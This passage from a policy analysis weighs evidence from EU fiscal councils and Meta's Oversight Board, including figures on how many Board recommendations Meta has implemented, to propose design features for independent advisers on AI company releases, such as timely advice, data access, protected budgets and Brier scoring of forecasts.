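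The study compares having a council with not having one, so it doesn't isolate the effect of comply-or-explain rules. The researchers couldn't determine whether features such as legal independence or a protected budget made councils more effective. They describe the influence of comply-or-explain duties as unclear and the experience so far as mixed.

Even the general result may not be causal, because a government that has decided to be careful with money might both create a council and forecast more honestly. European law reduces this selection problem, since it pushed many countries to create councils they might not have chosen. The researchers compared those councils with ones that countries set up on their own initiative, but had too few cases to find a reliable difference.

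The 2024 directive may allow a better test. If some governments adopt comply-or-explain rules later than others, researchers could compare the two groups' forecasts in the meantime. Governments had until 31 December 2025 to write the directive into national law, according to the European Commission's *Independent Fiscal Institutions* (2026), but almost half the councils surveyed for the Network of EU IFIs' *European Fiscal Monitor, Summer 2025* (2025) thought their country had not begun.

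The survey also gives some reassurance about independence, since fewer than 40 per cent of the councils considered their country's planned spending path plausible. Some of the others may have had no opinion, and all the councils might have been harsher without an official role, but formal links evidently haven't made them reliable supporters of their governments.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, funds an Oversight Board that reviews the company's decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The Board is not a foresight body, but its links to Meta differ in strength. Its rulings on individual posts are binding. Meta can reject its recommendations on wider policy but must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

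Meta has kept its promises to honour the Oversight Board's rulings and respond to its recommendations, according to the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. Counts of how many recommendations Meta has carried out vary with who does the counting and what they include. The table uses figures from the Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), as of 18 August 2025.

| Status of recommendation | Number | Share |
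|---|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta carried it out | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows that Meta partly carried it out | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this or already did, but has published no proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
| Meta left it out of its response or reframed it | 26 | 8% |

The Oversight Board can show that Meta has fully implemented about a fifth of its recommendations, or a third if partial implementation counts. The Board's headline figure of 74 per cent also includes work in progress and things Meta says it already does. Its five-year report goes further, stating that Meta "has implemented 75%" of more than 300 recommendations, a claim the detailed figures don't support.

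The Board at least asks Meta for proof. Meta also publishes its own progress list, which for late 2025 marked 6 of 43 policy recommendations as complete and 34 as in progress. The list may be weighted towards unfinished work, because it covers only some of the 326 recommendations that Meta had answered by then (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*).

Even when a company fully implements a recommendation, that doesn't prove the recommendation influenced it. Meta began labelling AI-made content in May 2024 after the Board recommended it, but might have done so anyway. When Meta says it already does what the Board recommends, it is saying that the recommendation didn't change its practice.

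The Board says Meta has followed all of its rulings. Even if that is true, it doesn't show that Meta would carry out every recommendation if those were binding too. A ruling usually concerns a single post, which Meta can restore with little effort, whereas a recommendation may require new software for billions of users. The Board also issued only 65 decisions in 2024, out of 558,235 appeals received that year. Meta probably accepted binding rulings because they required little of it. If Meta had to follow every recommendation too, the Board might make fewer or milder ones.

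### Design choices

The School of International Futures found no single feature that was enough to sustain foresight in government. The choices below can therefore support one another, but some have much better evidence than others.

The evidence best supports **delivering advice before the decision**. Advice arrived in time in Ireland and in the British flood case, but too late in Sweden and at Meta. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) describes 17 recommendations that the Board made about sweeping changes to Meta's content rules after Mark Zuckerberg had announced the changes. By then, a duty to respond could hardly affect the main decision. A rule for AI releases should therefore set the deadline for advice by counting back from the release date, and postpone the release if the company supplies its information late. The evidence is consistent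 across several countries, though the well-timed programmes also tended to have willing audiences.

**A named recipient with time and staff** also has fairly good evidence behind it, mostly from the same few evaluations. Sweden, like Hungary, had trouble with proposals too broad for any one ministry. Havas and colleagues recommend working out at the design stage how to coordinate the necessary people and money. In an AI company, the recipient should be the executive who can move the release date, with staff who have time to read the advice. But the recipient shouldn't also choose the advisers, because their support would then no longer be distant.

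The evidence for giving advisers **access to confidential data** is suggestive. Fiscal councils were associated with better budget forecasts, but not clearly with better forecasts of economic growth. Beetsma and colleagues think this may be because many outsiders forecast growth, while governments know far more than anyone else about their own finances. AI companies have a similar advantage over outside forecasters. *EU Independent Fiscal Institutions* concludes that better access to information could strengthen scrutiny. Advisers should have a right to the data, because those who depend on a company's goodwill for it face the soft pressure that Saurous described. Even the Oversight Board, which has binding powers, relies on Meta to answer its questions.

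The fiscal evidence on published replies is mixed. Meta left out or reframed 26 recommendations, ten more than a year earlier, which suggests that a company can avoid the original advice by replying to a weaker version of it. A good rule would require the company to quote each recommendation in full, accept or reject it, and give a date for any action. Someone outside the company should then check whether it acted. Details that would help an attacker could go to a regulator instead of the public.

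**A protected budget** helps protect against closure, which happened to the American and Israeli parliamentary bodies, but it is unclear how much it improves advice. The European Commission found that very few EU countries protect their councils' funding by law. Malta links it to inflation, Latvia requires enough to cover certain activities, and Portugal allows cuts only in exceptional circumstances. Money alone may not be enough, because some councils can't fill their posts at civil service salaries. The median council has only 6.5 staff. Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust and can't take back money it has already committed, but the trust covers its operations only through 2027. As that date approaches, the Board will have more reason to worry about Meta's opinion of it.

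**Fixed terms** are supported mainly by reasoning about incentives. They stop a decision-maker from dismissing an adviser over one unwelcome report, but if the terms are renewable, as on the EU's scientific panel, advisers still have a reason to please whoever grants the next one. A single long term would remove that incentive, but the body would lose experienced people. It would not change who gets appointed, so a rule should also bar the people who receive the advice from choosing the advisers.

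**Public scoring of past forecasts** gives forecasters a reason to be honest. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If forecasters believe the probability is *p* but report *q*, their expected score is:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

The last term is the penalty for shading, and it is zero only when forecasters report what they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is 30 per cent but reports 10 per cent expects a penalty of 0.04 on top of the 0.21 they would expect if they reported honestly.

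As in Abaluck's proposed tests, forecasters would have to be scored on events more frequent than disasters. Scoring also barely discourages small distortions. Someone who believes 22 per cent but reports 19, to stay under a 20 per cent trigger, expects a penalty of only 0.0009, which is too small to notice. A gradual rule would reduce the temptation. If required spending on safeguards rose steadily as the forecast went from 10 to 30 per cent, lowering the forecast by three points would save a company only a little money.
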